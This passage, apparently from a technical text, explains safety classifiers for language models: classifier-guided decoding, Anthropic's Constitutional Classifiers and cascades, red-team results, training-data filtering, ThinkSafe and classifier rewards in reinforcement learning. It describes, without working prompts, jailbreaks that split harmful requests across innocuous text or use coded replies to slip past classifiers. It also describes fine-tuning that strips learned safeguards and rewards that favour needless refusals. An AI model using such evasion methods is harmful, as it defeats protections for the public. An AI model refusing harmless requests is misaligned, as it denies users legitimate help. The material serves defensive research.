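The first factor on the right comes from the generator and the second from the classifier. Suppose the generator gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the classifier estimates a 0.1 probability that the reply will turn out safe after the first word and 0.9 after the second. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the generator should now choose the second word 86% of the time. The classifier has to forecast how a partial reply will end, as StreamGuard learns to do.

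Scoring candidate words during generation takes far more computation than filtering a finished reply. Scoring 50 candidates at each step of a 200-token reply would require 10,000 scores, while a filter on the finished reply needs one. Some methods instead adjust the generator's internal activations in a direction that improves the classifier's score, but this also requires extra computation at each token. Xu and colleagues left the best-known method of this kind, from 2019, out of their experiments, citing evidence that it was slow and not necessarily better than training the generator with a control token, a label in its input that specifies the kind of reply to write. A later method achieved similar steering with much less computation.

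Forbidding certain words during generation takes much less computation, but when Xu and colleagues tried this with two public word lists, BlenderBot still produced offensive replies using permitted words. A safety classifier flagged 10.0% of its replies to Reddit conversations without a list, 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with the other.

### Judging the reply together with the request

Most filters in current products are closer to Xu and colleagues' design than to guided decoding, but they face far more sophisticated attacks than users swearing at a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues' Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 used one classifier for the user's message and another that read only the reply. Together they cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They also increased the compute needed to run the model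 by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues found that two types of attack could still get past this pair of classifiers. One scatters pieces of a harmful request through innocuous material so that the input classifier doesn't flag it. The other gets the generator to answer in coded language that looks harmless when read without the request. These attacks also make the generator worse at its task, which makes them less useful to the attacker. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. But the wide gap between these results suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

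An output classifier that reads only the reply can't detect a code whose key is in the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the user's input. It first scores the request by itself, then scores the reply in full context as it is generated, a batch of tokens at a time. Anthropic's existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training.

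To compare separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues paid outside red-teamers to look for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most questions in a field. The red-teamers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers, or 0.01871 per thousand queries. They found 2 in about 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier, or 0.00885 per thousand.

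The rate fell by more than half, but the comparison rests on only a few vulnerabilities. The new system had two in 226,000 queries, where the older system's rate would have produced about four. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about a quarter of the time. The new system also used a larger model to judge the replies, which increased the compute needed for classification by 50%, so context may not explain all of the improvement. Still, other red-teaming evidence also suggests that the new system is more robust. Red-teamers found four attacks that got the old system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work, but only one that did so on the new system, after 100 hours.

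### Cascades

A cascade reduces the cost by running a cheap classifier on everything and a better one only on the suspicious cases. If the cheap classifier costs k₁ per exchange, the better one costs k₂, and a share q of the traffic goes on to the better one, the average cost is

$$k_1+q\,k_2$$

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the better second one, which received about 10% of traffic. Setting k₂, the second classifier's compute, to 1 gives an average compute of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 for the cascade. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that because it runs on all traffic.

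The system refuses only if the second, more accurate classifier also flags the exchange. The first classifier, which uses less compute, can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users, so the developer can give it a low threshold. A low threshold is important because the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the first one flags. If the first classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges, the cascade can't catch more than 95%, however good the second classifier is. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

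Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first-stage screen detects topics such as biology, while theirs detects attempts to get harmful content. A topic screen should be harder to evade, since an attacker would have to hide the whole subject, but it also sends harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the classifier that uses more compute.

The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. Newer models and more efficient software account for a threefold saving, so the cascade itself accounts for a factor of about 1.8, though the rounded figures above would imply 2.3. Red-teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the exchange classifier's rate, so the saving does not seem to have reduced robustness.

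### The Constitutional Classifiers++ system

In the final system, a linear probe on the generator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, serves as an almost cost-free first stage. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a hypothetical example, if the probe gives a suspicious exchange a logit of 3 and the classifier gives it −5, the combined logit is −0.6, which corresponds to a score of 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the exchange would pass.

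Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier works better than using either alone, because their errors overlap less than those of two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compared how classifiers ranked the red-team exchanges they had used to test the probe. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than a smaller text classifier's ranking did. In their tests, pairing the Haiku classifier with the probe stopped more attacks and used less compute than pairing it with the smaller text classifier.

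The next table compares the four systems. It shows each system's compute relative to that of the separate input and output classifiers. The refusal rate is the share of real traffic that each system flagged.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusal rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
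| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about 40 times less than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the separate classifiers. The traffic figures make this saving plausible. Running an updated Haiku classifier on all traffic would cost about 50 in the table's units, a third of the exchange classifier's 150. The probe sent only 5.5% of traffic on to that classifier, which brings its cost down to about 2.75, most of the 3.5 reported for the whole system. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

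The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, without acting on it. Of every million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage, which would clear all but about 500. Those 500 may include harmful attempts, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for the 2025 classifiers, but in the table the final system refused slightly more often than the two systems before it.

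The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. Nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. But with only one vulnerability found, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which includes the rates of all the earlier systems. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the red-teaming rules before testing the cascades. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with marking criteria, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. The data therefore support the claim that the final system needs far less compute and is roughly as robust as its predecessors, but they don't establish that it is more robust.

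Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the software around a filter could let attacks through, even if the classifier itself worked perfectly.

### Tests from outside Anthropic

Anthropic recruited outside red-teamers for all these comparisons, but it designed the tests, wrote the rules, graded the results and decided when to publish. The most direct outside evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that American and British government institutes examined several earlier versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and that their findings led to changes. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the reward programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, although the paid red-teamers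 had found none. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems".

Later models offer less direct evidence, because Anthropic has kept changing its classifiers. In the summer of 2026, a jailbreak technique that worked on its newest models prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It is much easier to achieve a high block rate on a known technique than on the next one, for the same reasons that attackers' successes are correlated.

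The best independent comparison comes from FAR.AI, a research organisation that had also red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, and the estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold. The test covered each model's complete defences, including its training to refuse, so we can't tell from it how much the filters contributed. A cost of $14,000 is a serious obstacle for a casual attacker, but not for a well-funded group or a state.

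## Filtering training data so that the generator needs less filtering

A live filter has to run on every reply, and anyone who has the generator's weights can run the generator without it. Xu and colleagues therefore also used their classifier on the generator's training data, so that the generator would write fewer unsafe replies. A developer can delete unsafe examples, tag them, or replace the unsafe replies in them. The developer can also have the generator write new replies and train it on the ones the classifier accepts.

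### Deleting flagged examples

A training example for a chatbot consists of a context and a reply to imitate. To clean the data, the developer runs the classifier on every example, deletes those it flags and trains the generator on the rest. Xu and colleagues tried two versions of this on BlenderBot's Reddit data. One deleted an example if the classifier flagged its context or its reply, which left 70% of the data. The other deleted everything by authors who had more than 12% of their posts flagged, which left 30%.

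They then trained chatbots with 400 million parameters on each version and had them reply to Reddit conversations. A safety classifier flagged 15.9% of replies from the chatbot trained on all the data, 11.1% after deletion by author and 5.8% after deletion by example. Deletion by author discarded more data but reduced flagged replies less, probably because many people who are usually civil sometimes post something offensive. After both chatbots were trained further on friendly conversations, their rates were nearly equal (6.4% and 6.8%).

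Deleting unsafe training examples can leave a chatbot unprepared for hostile users. If the developer removes every context that contains an insult, the chatbot is never trained on a civil answer to one. It then relies on habits learned from friendlier conversations, such as agreeing with the user or repeating the user's words. In one test conversation, a user talked about going to the park to take people's belongings, and the ordinary BlenderBot replied that it sounded like a lot of fun. Hostility is also common, and Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Hill and colleagues that people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with another person.

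Direct evidence for this weakness is limited because Xu and colleagues did not run their adversarial test on the chatbots trained with deletion. They did test DialoGPT, whose developers had excluded offensive Reddit forums from its training data. Judges accepted 52.8% or 61.7% of its replies, depending on a minimum-length setting, compared with 57.2% for a chatbot trained on Reddit without that step. Removing the forums doesn't seem to have helped against provocation, though the two chatbots also differed in other ways.

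### Asking for a safe reply with a tag

With control tags, the developer keeps all the data. The classifier scores each reply in the training set, and the developer adds "Safe" or "Unsafe" to the end of the reply's context based on that score. The generator learns to write replies that match the tag. At run time, the system adds "Safe" to the end of every context. The generator learns to estimate P(r | c, safe) directly, whereas classifier-guided decoding computes it token by token.

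In a chatbot with 400 million parameters, the "Safe" tag reduced the share of replies to Reddit conversations that were flagged from 16.1% to 6.1%. When Xu and colleagues added the tag to the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot by fine-tuning alone, the share fell only from 10.0% to 8.0%. A tag for a calm tone lowered the smaller chatbot's share to 3.8%, but in the adversarial test judges accepted 60.0% of its calm replies, compared with 62.2% of an untagged chatbot's replies.

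Tags also carry a risk for open-weight models. When the tag was set to "Unsafe", the classifier flagged 74.4% of the small chatbot's replies. Anyone who can change the tag can therefore ask for offensive replies, and the chatbot will be better at writing them than if it had been trained without tags.

### Baked-in safety

Xu and colleagues' baked-in safety method keeps the hostile contexts in the training data but changes the replies the generator learns to produce. If the classifier flags the last message of the context or the reply to it, the developer replaces the reply with a safe one, such as an offer to talk about paddleboarding. The generator then trains on the altered data in the usual way and needs no classifier at run time.

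The developer also chooses how often the altered examples appear in training. The table shows how this frequency affected BlenderBot's replies to Reddit conversations. The flags come from Dinan and colleagues' 2019 classifier.

| Weight of the altered examples | Replies flagged | Subject changed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (original BlenderBot) | 10.0% | – |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 12.6% |
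| 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% |

Xu and colleagues chose the last setting for their tests with people. Some of its improvement is automatic, because an offer to change the subject, say to paddleboarding, is hardly ever offensive. If BlenderBot had changed the subject in a random 66.1% of conversations, the share of replies flagged would have fallen to about 3.4%. It fell to 0.9%, so the model must have learned something about which conversations were risky, or improved its other replies.

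Even so, BlenderBot changed the subject far too often. A version trained this way from scratch did so in 97.2% of Reddit conversations. The deletion experiment had removed about 30% of the Reddit examples, which suggests that fewer than half of the subject changes were needed.

In friendly chats with people, neither version changed the subject at a measurable rate. In the adversarial test, judges accepted 75.6% of replies from the fine-tuned version and 68.3% from the version trained from scratch, compared with 87.2% for a live filter with the same kind of classifier. Oddly, the version trained from scratch nearly always changed the subject on Reddit but still failed in almost a third of the hostile conversations. It may have learned to associate changing the subject with the style of Reddit posts more than with offensive content.

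### Fine-tuning on the generator's own accepted replies

A modern chat model can write a better refusal than a canned change of subject. The developer can therefore sample replies from the generator, discard those that a guard flags and fine-tune the generator on the rest. Suppose the guard accepts a share α of the generator's replies to a context. The accepted replies have the distribution

$$p^{+}(r\mid c)=\begin{cases}p(r\mid c)/\alpha & \text{if the guard accepts } r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

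Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, show why this is a good target for a model whose other abilities the developer wants to keep. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For any distribution q that contains only accepted replies,

$$\text{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)=-\log\alpha+\text{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p^{+})$$

The first term is the smallest change needed to satisfy the guard. It is 0.01 if the guard already accepts 99% of replies and 1.61 if it accepts 20%. The second term is zero only when q equals p⁺, so the generator's own accepted replies require the smallest change. Safe replies from another model usually require a larger one. The difference can matter in practice. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on safe replies from a DeepSeek model of similar size, its average score on reasoning tests fell by 22.6 points.

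Simple filtering has a serious weakness, however. It produces few examples for the prompts that the generator handles badly, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. Lee and colleagues tested a version that samples five replies to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if the guard accepts all five. The chance of keeping a prompt is then α⁵, or 77% if the generator is safe 95% of the time but only 3% if it is safe half the time. After this training, Qwen3-8B's average failure rate was 21.3%, slightly worse than the 19.6% it started with. (The average covers harmful replies on three benchmarks and refusals of harmless prompts on a fourth.)

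ThinkSafe, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, gets round this with a temporary instruction:

1. For each harmful prompt, the developer tells the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes its reasoning and a refusal.
2. For each harmless prompt, the model answers without any such instruction.
3. Llama Guard 3 checks all the replies, and the developer discards those it flags.
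4. The developer removes the instruction from the examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so that it learns to refuse without being told.

For harmful prompts, the instruction changes which safe replies are likely, so the target is no longer exactly p⁺. The instruction still lowered Qwen3-8B's average failure rate to 4.5%. The comparison with simple filtering somewhat exaggerates the instruction's value, because the rule that all five replies must pass was very strict.

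The next table shows results before and after ThinkSafe. Reasoning is the average accuracy on four tests of mathematics and science.

| Model | Harmful replies, HarmBench | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4% → 40.4% | 52.8% → 38.0% | 5.2% → 6.4% | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% → 9.6% | 43.0% → 7.5% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.5 → 77.2 |
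| Qwen3-32B | 35.7% → 10.5% | 36.5% → 7.2% | 1.6% → 4.4% | 82.7 → 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% → 27.1% | 49.7% → 21.2% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 67.7 → 67.6 |

ThinkSafe made all four models much safer without a notable loss of reasoning ability, but each refused slightly more harmless prompts. The refusals had to include the model's reasoning, because Qwen3-4B's reasoning score dropped from 77.2 to 57.8 when Lee and colleagues removed that reasoning from the training examples.

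The guard probably contributed little to the results. It rejected 4.8% of Qwen3-0.6B's replies to harmful prompts, 0.35% of Qwen3-4B's and 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's, so the larger models would have had almost the same training data without it. Replacing Llama Guard 3 with WildGuard hardly changed the results. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the method does not depend on a particular guard, but it could also mean that the guard has very little effect. The guard may matter more for weaker models, since it rejected 12.9% of the smallest DeepSeek model's replies to harmful prompts.

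In the tests, Llama Guard 3 also judged whether replies were harmful. If it mistakes some type of harmful reply for a safe one, such replies can enter the training data and then pass the test. The WildGuard version scored about as well under the same judge, so the gains don't come simply from using one guard for both jobs. The judge's errors remain, however. The method also assumes that the model has already learned to refuse, which may not be true of a base model. The tests covered only single-turn prompts.

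### Filtering web text before pretraining

Developers also use classifiers to filter the web text used to pretrain language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their full pipeline had two stages. The first kept every document with fewer than two terms from a keyword list, which was over 90% of them. In the second, a fine-tuned ModernBERT encoder scored the remaining documents and removed those above a threshold.

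O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on data filtered with the keyword list alone and another that added the encoder only for the final 50 billion of its 550 billion training tokens. In that final stage, the list alone removed 9.4% of documents, while the list and encoder together removed 5.0%. The encoder therefore mainly kept harmless biology documents that the list alone would have removed. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology, falling to chance level in one format, with no visible loss of general ability. These questions test knowledge related to weapons rather than the ability to make one.

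This kind of filtering removes knowledge but doesn't teach a model how to reply. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its context, for example in a retrieved document. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined deletion with modern versions of tags and baked-in replies. Two classifiers scored web pages for harm, and the higher score was used so that fewer harmful pages would be missed. A language model rewrote harmful text to explain its subject safely. For instance, it turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The worst pages also became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. A special tag marked harmful passages, and at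 run time the system favoured continuations in which the model was unlikely to produce that tag.

Together, these measures cut the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not fall, but the model refused harmless requests somewhat more often. The combined result doesn't show how much the classifier-based deletion contributed.

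Commercial developers also combine data filtering with later safety training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text, then training a separate safety model and merging its behaviour into the main model.

### Cost, removal and lasting mistakes

Most of these methods add no classifier work at run time. They need extra compute only once, during training, and the amount can be small. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their encoder used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. ThinkSafe took about three hours on two H100 processors for Qwen3-0.6B, including data generation. A live filter can also use little compute, around 1% of the generator's in Anthropic's latest system, but it has to run on every reply.

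For an open-weight model, the bigger advantage is that nobody can remove the protection by deleting a separate program. But people can still fine-tune the model, which can quickly weaken the behavior it learned. When Xu and colleagues trained a small chatbot from scratch with baked-in replies, the classifier flagged only 0.05% of its replies to Reddit conversations. After fine-tuning on ordinary friendly chat, it flagged 13.2%. Including the altered examples in the fine-tuning, at three times the usual weight, reduced the rate to 0.2%. ThinkSafe's refusals are also learned, so later fine-tuning could weaken them too.

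Missing knowledge is harder to restore. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, over ten times as much as earlier protections added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activations on dangerous topics, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. However, no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and relevant documents in the prompt. Filtering is also unlikely to protect as well against insults, because they require no rare knowledge.

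The main disadvantage of filtering the training data is that the classifier's mistakes affect what the generator learns. A false positive can teach the generator to avoid a whole subject, and correcting that means training the generator again. With a live filter, a false positive affects only one reply, and the developer can fix the problem by moving the threshold or retraining the classifier. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes HarmFormer, a web-text classifier that distinguishes toxic pages from pages that merely discuss a harmful topic. Most of HarmFormer's false positives were still pages that report on harm. Deleting them would leave the generator with less of the material it needs to discuss abuse or violence responsibly.

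A filter that rejects few replies can't change their average quality much. Llama Guard 3 rejected 0.74% of Qwen3-8B's replies to harmless prompts, so removing the rejected replies can change the average quality of the set by at most 0.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. But if most of the rejected replies were answers to chemistry questions, the training data could lose many of its examples of helpful chemistry answers, even though the average barely changed.

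Developers can counter this by adding harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes balancing refusals with helpful answers to questions about safety topics and to harmless requests worded like unsafe ones. These examples serve the same purpose as hard negatives in a classifier's training data, but they teach the generator when not to refuse.

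## The classifier's score as a reward in reinforcement learning

ThinkSafe filters the generator's replies once, before training starts, whereas reinforcement learning scores new replies throughout training. The generator produces a batch of replies, the classifier scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated generator then produces the next batch. A safe reply that was rare at the start can become common without anyone supplying an example of it.

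### From scores to updates

Reinforcement learning researchers call the generator the policy, hence the symbol π in the formulas below. (This has nothing to do with the written policy that defines "unsafe".) RSafe, the reasoning guard, learned through GRPO, and a developer can train a generator in the same way. The generator writes a group of G replies to the same context, and the training program turns the classifier's score for each reply into a reward, ρ. As with RSafe, replies with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. The standard method also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantage of reply i, which sets the direction and strength of its update, is

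$$A_i=\frac{\rho_i-\text{mean}(\rho_1,\dots,\rho_G)}{\text{std}(\rho_1,\dots,\rho_G)}$$

Suppose the classifier gives four replies probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.05 of being safe, and the program uses these as rewards. Their mean is 0.595 and their standard deviation is 0.39, so the advantages are about 0.99, 0.91, −0.50 and −1.40. The update reinforces the first two replies by similar amounts and penalizes the last most strongly.

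GRPO can use the same group of replies for several updates, so it limits how much those updates can change the generator. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, which used eight replies per prompt, a good reply received no further credit once its probability had risen by 20%, and the generator then had to write new replies.

Over the whole of training, the method tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi}\big[\rho(c,r)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

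The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty for moving away from π_ref, which is usually the generator before this training. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the generator could drift into text that scores well, even if the text no longer makes sense.

### The link between reward and filtering

For each context, this objective has an exact solution:

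$$\pi^*(r\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid c)\,e^{\rho(c,r)/\beta}$$

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best distribution, solve the formula for ρ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*\big)$$

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J is highest when π equals π*.

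Suppose the original generator is equally likely to write either of two replies, with rewards of 0.98 and 0.05. The optimal generator writes the higher-reward reply 72% of the time if β is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time if β is 0.1.

The link to filtering appears when the reward is the logarithm of p_safe, the classifier's probability that the reply is safe, and β is 1. The exponential then cancels the logarithm:

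$$\pi^*(r\mid c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid c)\,p_{\text{safe}}(c,r)$$

A simple filter produces the same distribution by drawing replies from the original generator, accepting each with probability p_safe, until one is accepted. By Bayes' rule, this is also the distribution that classifier-guided decoding and the "Safe" control tag are meant to produce. For other values of β, the filter accepts a reply with probability p_safe^(1/β), so lowering β from 1 to 0.5 cuts the acceptance rate of a reply with a p_safe of 0.1 from 10% to 1%.

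A reward of 1 for safe replies and 0 for unsafe ones works almost like a hard filter. It multiplies the odds of a safe reply by e^(1/β) and leaves the relative probabilities of the safe replies unchanged. At the β of 0.04 that Lee and colleagues used, the multiplier is about 72 billion, so the optimum is practically the same as p⁺, the distribution of the generator's own accepted replies. p⁺ is also the target of fine-tuning on filtered replies.

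### Reinforcement learning against offline filtering

The two methods have almost the same ideal result, but they can differ a lot in practice. Lee and colleagues compared them on Qwen3-0.6B. For GRPO, they took the guard's probabilities for the words "safe" and "unsafe" and used the reward

$$\rho_{\text{safe}}=\frac{P(\text{“safe”}\mid c,r)}{P(\text{“safe”}\mid c,r)+P(\text{“unsafe”}\mid c,r)}$$

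The classifier's reward is 1 minus the unsafety score s(c, r). It was combined with a format reward for marking off the reasoning section correctly. The failure rate in the table is the same average as in the previous section, and the times include data generation.

| Training | Failure rate | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO with the guard's reward | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
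| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL penalty on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

GRPO reduced failures less than ThinkSafe and took seven times as long. One likely reason is that GRPO can reinforce a refusal only if the generator writes one. If the generator refuses a harmful prompt 5% of the time, about two thirds of the groups of eight replies contain no refusal. ThinkSafe avoids this problem by temporarily instructing the generator to refuse.

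On-policy self-distillation avoids this problem differently. The generator writes a reply, and a frozen copy of the generator that has been told which prompts are harmful supplies a target for each token. This method needed no classifier and failed less often than GRPO. But the comparison covers only one small model, and it gives GRPO a single failure rate that combines harmful replies with needless refusals.

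### Binary, probability and log-odds rewards

Lee and colleagues used the classifier's probability as the reward, but a developer can transform it first. The next table shows how four choices of reward would change the advantages of the replies in the earlier example. The binary reward is 1 if the probability of safety is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Reply at 0.98 | Reply at 0.95 | Reply at 0.40 | Reply at 0.05 |
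|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Binary | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Probability | 0.99 | 0.91 | −0.50 | −1.40 |
| Log of the probability | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.07 | −1.65 |
| Log-odds | 1.11 | 0.76 | −0.47 | −1.40 |

A binary reward ignores small differences in confidence, which are often noise. But it gives no training signal when every reply in a group gets the same verdict. If the classifier labels 95% of the generator's replies safe, this happens in about two thirds of groups of eight, and the computation used on those groups is wasted.

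Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward penalizes most heavily the replies that the classifier is most certain are unsafe. In the example, the reply at 0.40 even gets a slightly positive advantage, because the reply at 0.05 lowers the average so much.

Log-odds also magnify differences between replies that are almost certainly safe. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much reward as a rise from 0.50 to 0.91. That helps if differences between the classifier's extreme scores reflect real differences in safety, but many classifiers are overconfident, and much of the generator's training would then go toward raising scores without making replies safer.

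Dividing by the standard deviation can cause a similar problem with any graded reward. Four replies with probabilities of 0.990, 0.991, 0.992 and 0.993 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update is about as strong as in the earlier group, where the scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.98.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary guards make poor rewards because their probabilities are either too close to 0 and 1 or too flat. This is a problem mainly because such scores lose information. If a guard gives 0.999 to nearly every acceptable reply and 0.001 to the rest, the generator can't learn from it that one bad reply is less bad than another. The paper also calls the signal from such guards "effectively non-differentiable", but this matters little for GRPO, which never differentiates the reward.

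### When the safest reply is a needless refusal

Suppose the user in the example asked how to kill a mosquito. The reply scored 0.98 refuses, and the reply scored 0.95 gives a correct and harmless answer. GRPO reinforces both replies, but the refusal more. At the optimum, with a probability reward and a β of 0.04, the 0.03 difference in reward multiplies the odds of the refusal over the answer by e^0.75, or about 2.1.

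The classifier's score is correct here, because the refusal is safe. But the reward doesn't measure usefulness, so developers usually add a helpfulness score, often from a second model. The next table uses invented numbers to compare three ways of combining the scores. With the gate, the reward equals the helpfulness score if the safety score is at least 0.5, and is zero otherwise.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Average | Product | Gate |
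|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detailed dangerous answer | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Safe and useful answer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

All three rank the safe and useful answer first. However, some requests have no such answer, so the choice is between the dangerous answer and the refusal. The average scores these two almost equally, and lowering the weight on safety from 50% to 45% would put the dangerous answer ahead. With a product or a gate, a high helpfulness score can't make up for a very low safety score. A weakness of the gate is that a reply gains its whole reward at once when it moves from just below the threshold to just above it.

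A constraint removes the need to choose a weight in advance. The developer maximises helpfulness h on the condition that the average cost C, a measure of harm, stays at or below a limit d. The training program turns this into the reward

$$\rho=h(c,r)-\lambda\,C(c,r)$$

and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ as training proceeds. When the average cost is above d, λ rises and safety counts for more. When the average cost is below d, λ falls, though never below zero, and the generator can concentrate on helpfulness. Because the condition applies to the average, a few very harmful replies can still occur if enough others are well below the limit.

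### Absolute safety and relative preference

Helpfulness scores usually come from a preference model, which learns from people's choices between two replies. If R is its score, the usual assumption is that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(R(c,A)-R(c,B)\big)$$

Only the difference between two replies' scores matters when training a preference model, so scores of 3 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as −3 and −5. The model can therefore rank two replies without indicating whether either is acceptable. A safety classifier learns from absolute labels and can reject both replies, but its training doesn't teach it to rank two safe replies by quality.

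GRPO compares replies only within a group, so it does not need a score with an absolute zero, but a filter or a constraint does. If both replies to a harmful request are dangerous, the less dangerous one ranks higher but still breaks the limit.

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good behaviour into 23 rules and asked people to provoke DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow into breaking them. They trained one model to estimate the probability that a reply had broken a rule and others to predict which reply people preferred, then used both kinds of score in Sparrow's reward. When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so 8% of the time, about a third as often as the chatbot it started from.

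Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a constraint in *Safe RLHF*. Their cost model C learns from comparisons and absolute labels at once. For a reply a that people judged more harmful than a reply b, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(C_a-C_b\big)-\log\sigma\big(y_aC_a\big)-\log\sigma\big(y_bC_b\big)$$

Here y is 1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term ranks the two replies. The other terms push unsafe replies above zero and safe ones below it, which makes zero a meaningful limit for the constraint. Human evaluators judged 53% of replies to the test prompts from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, to be harmful before training, and 2.5% after three rounds.

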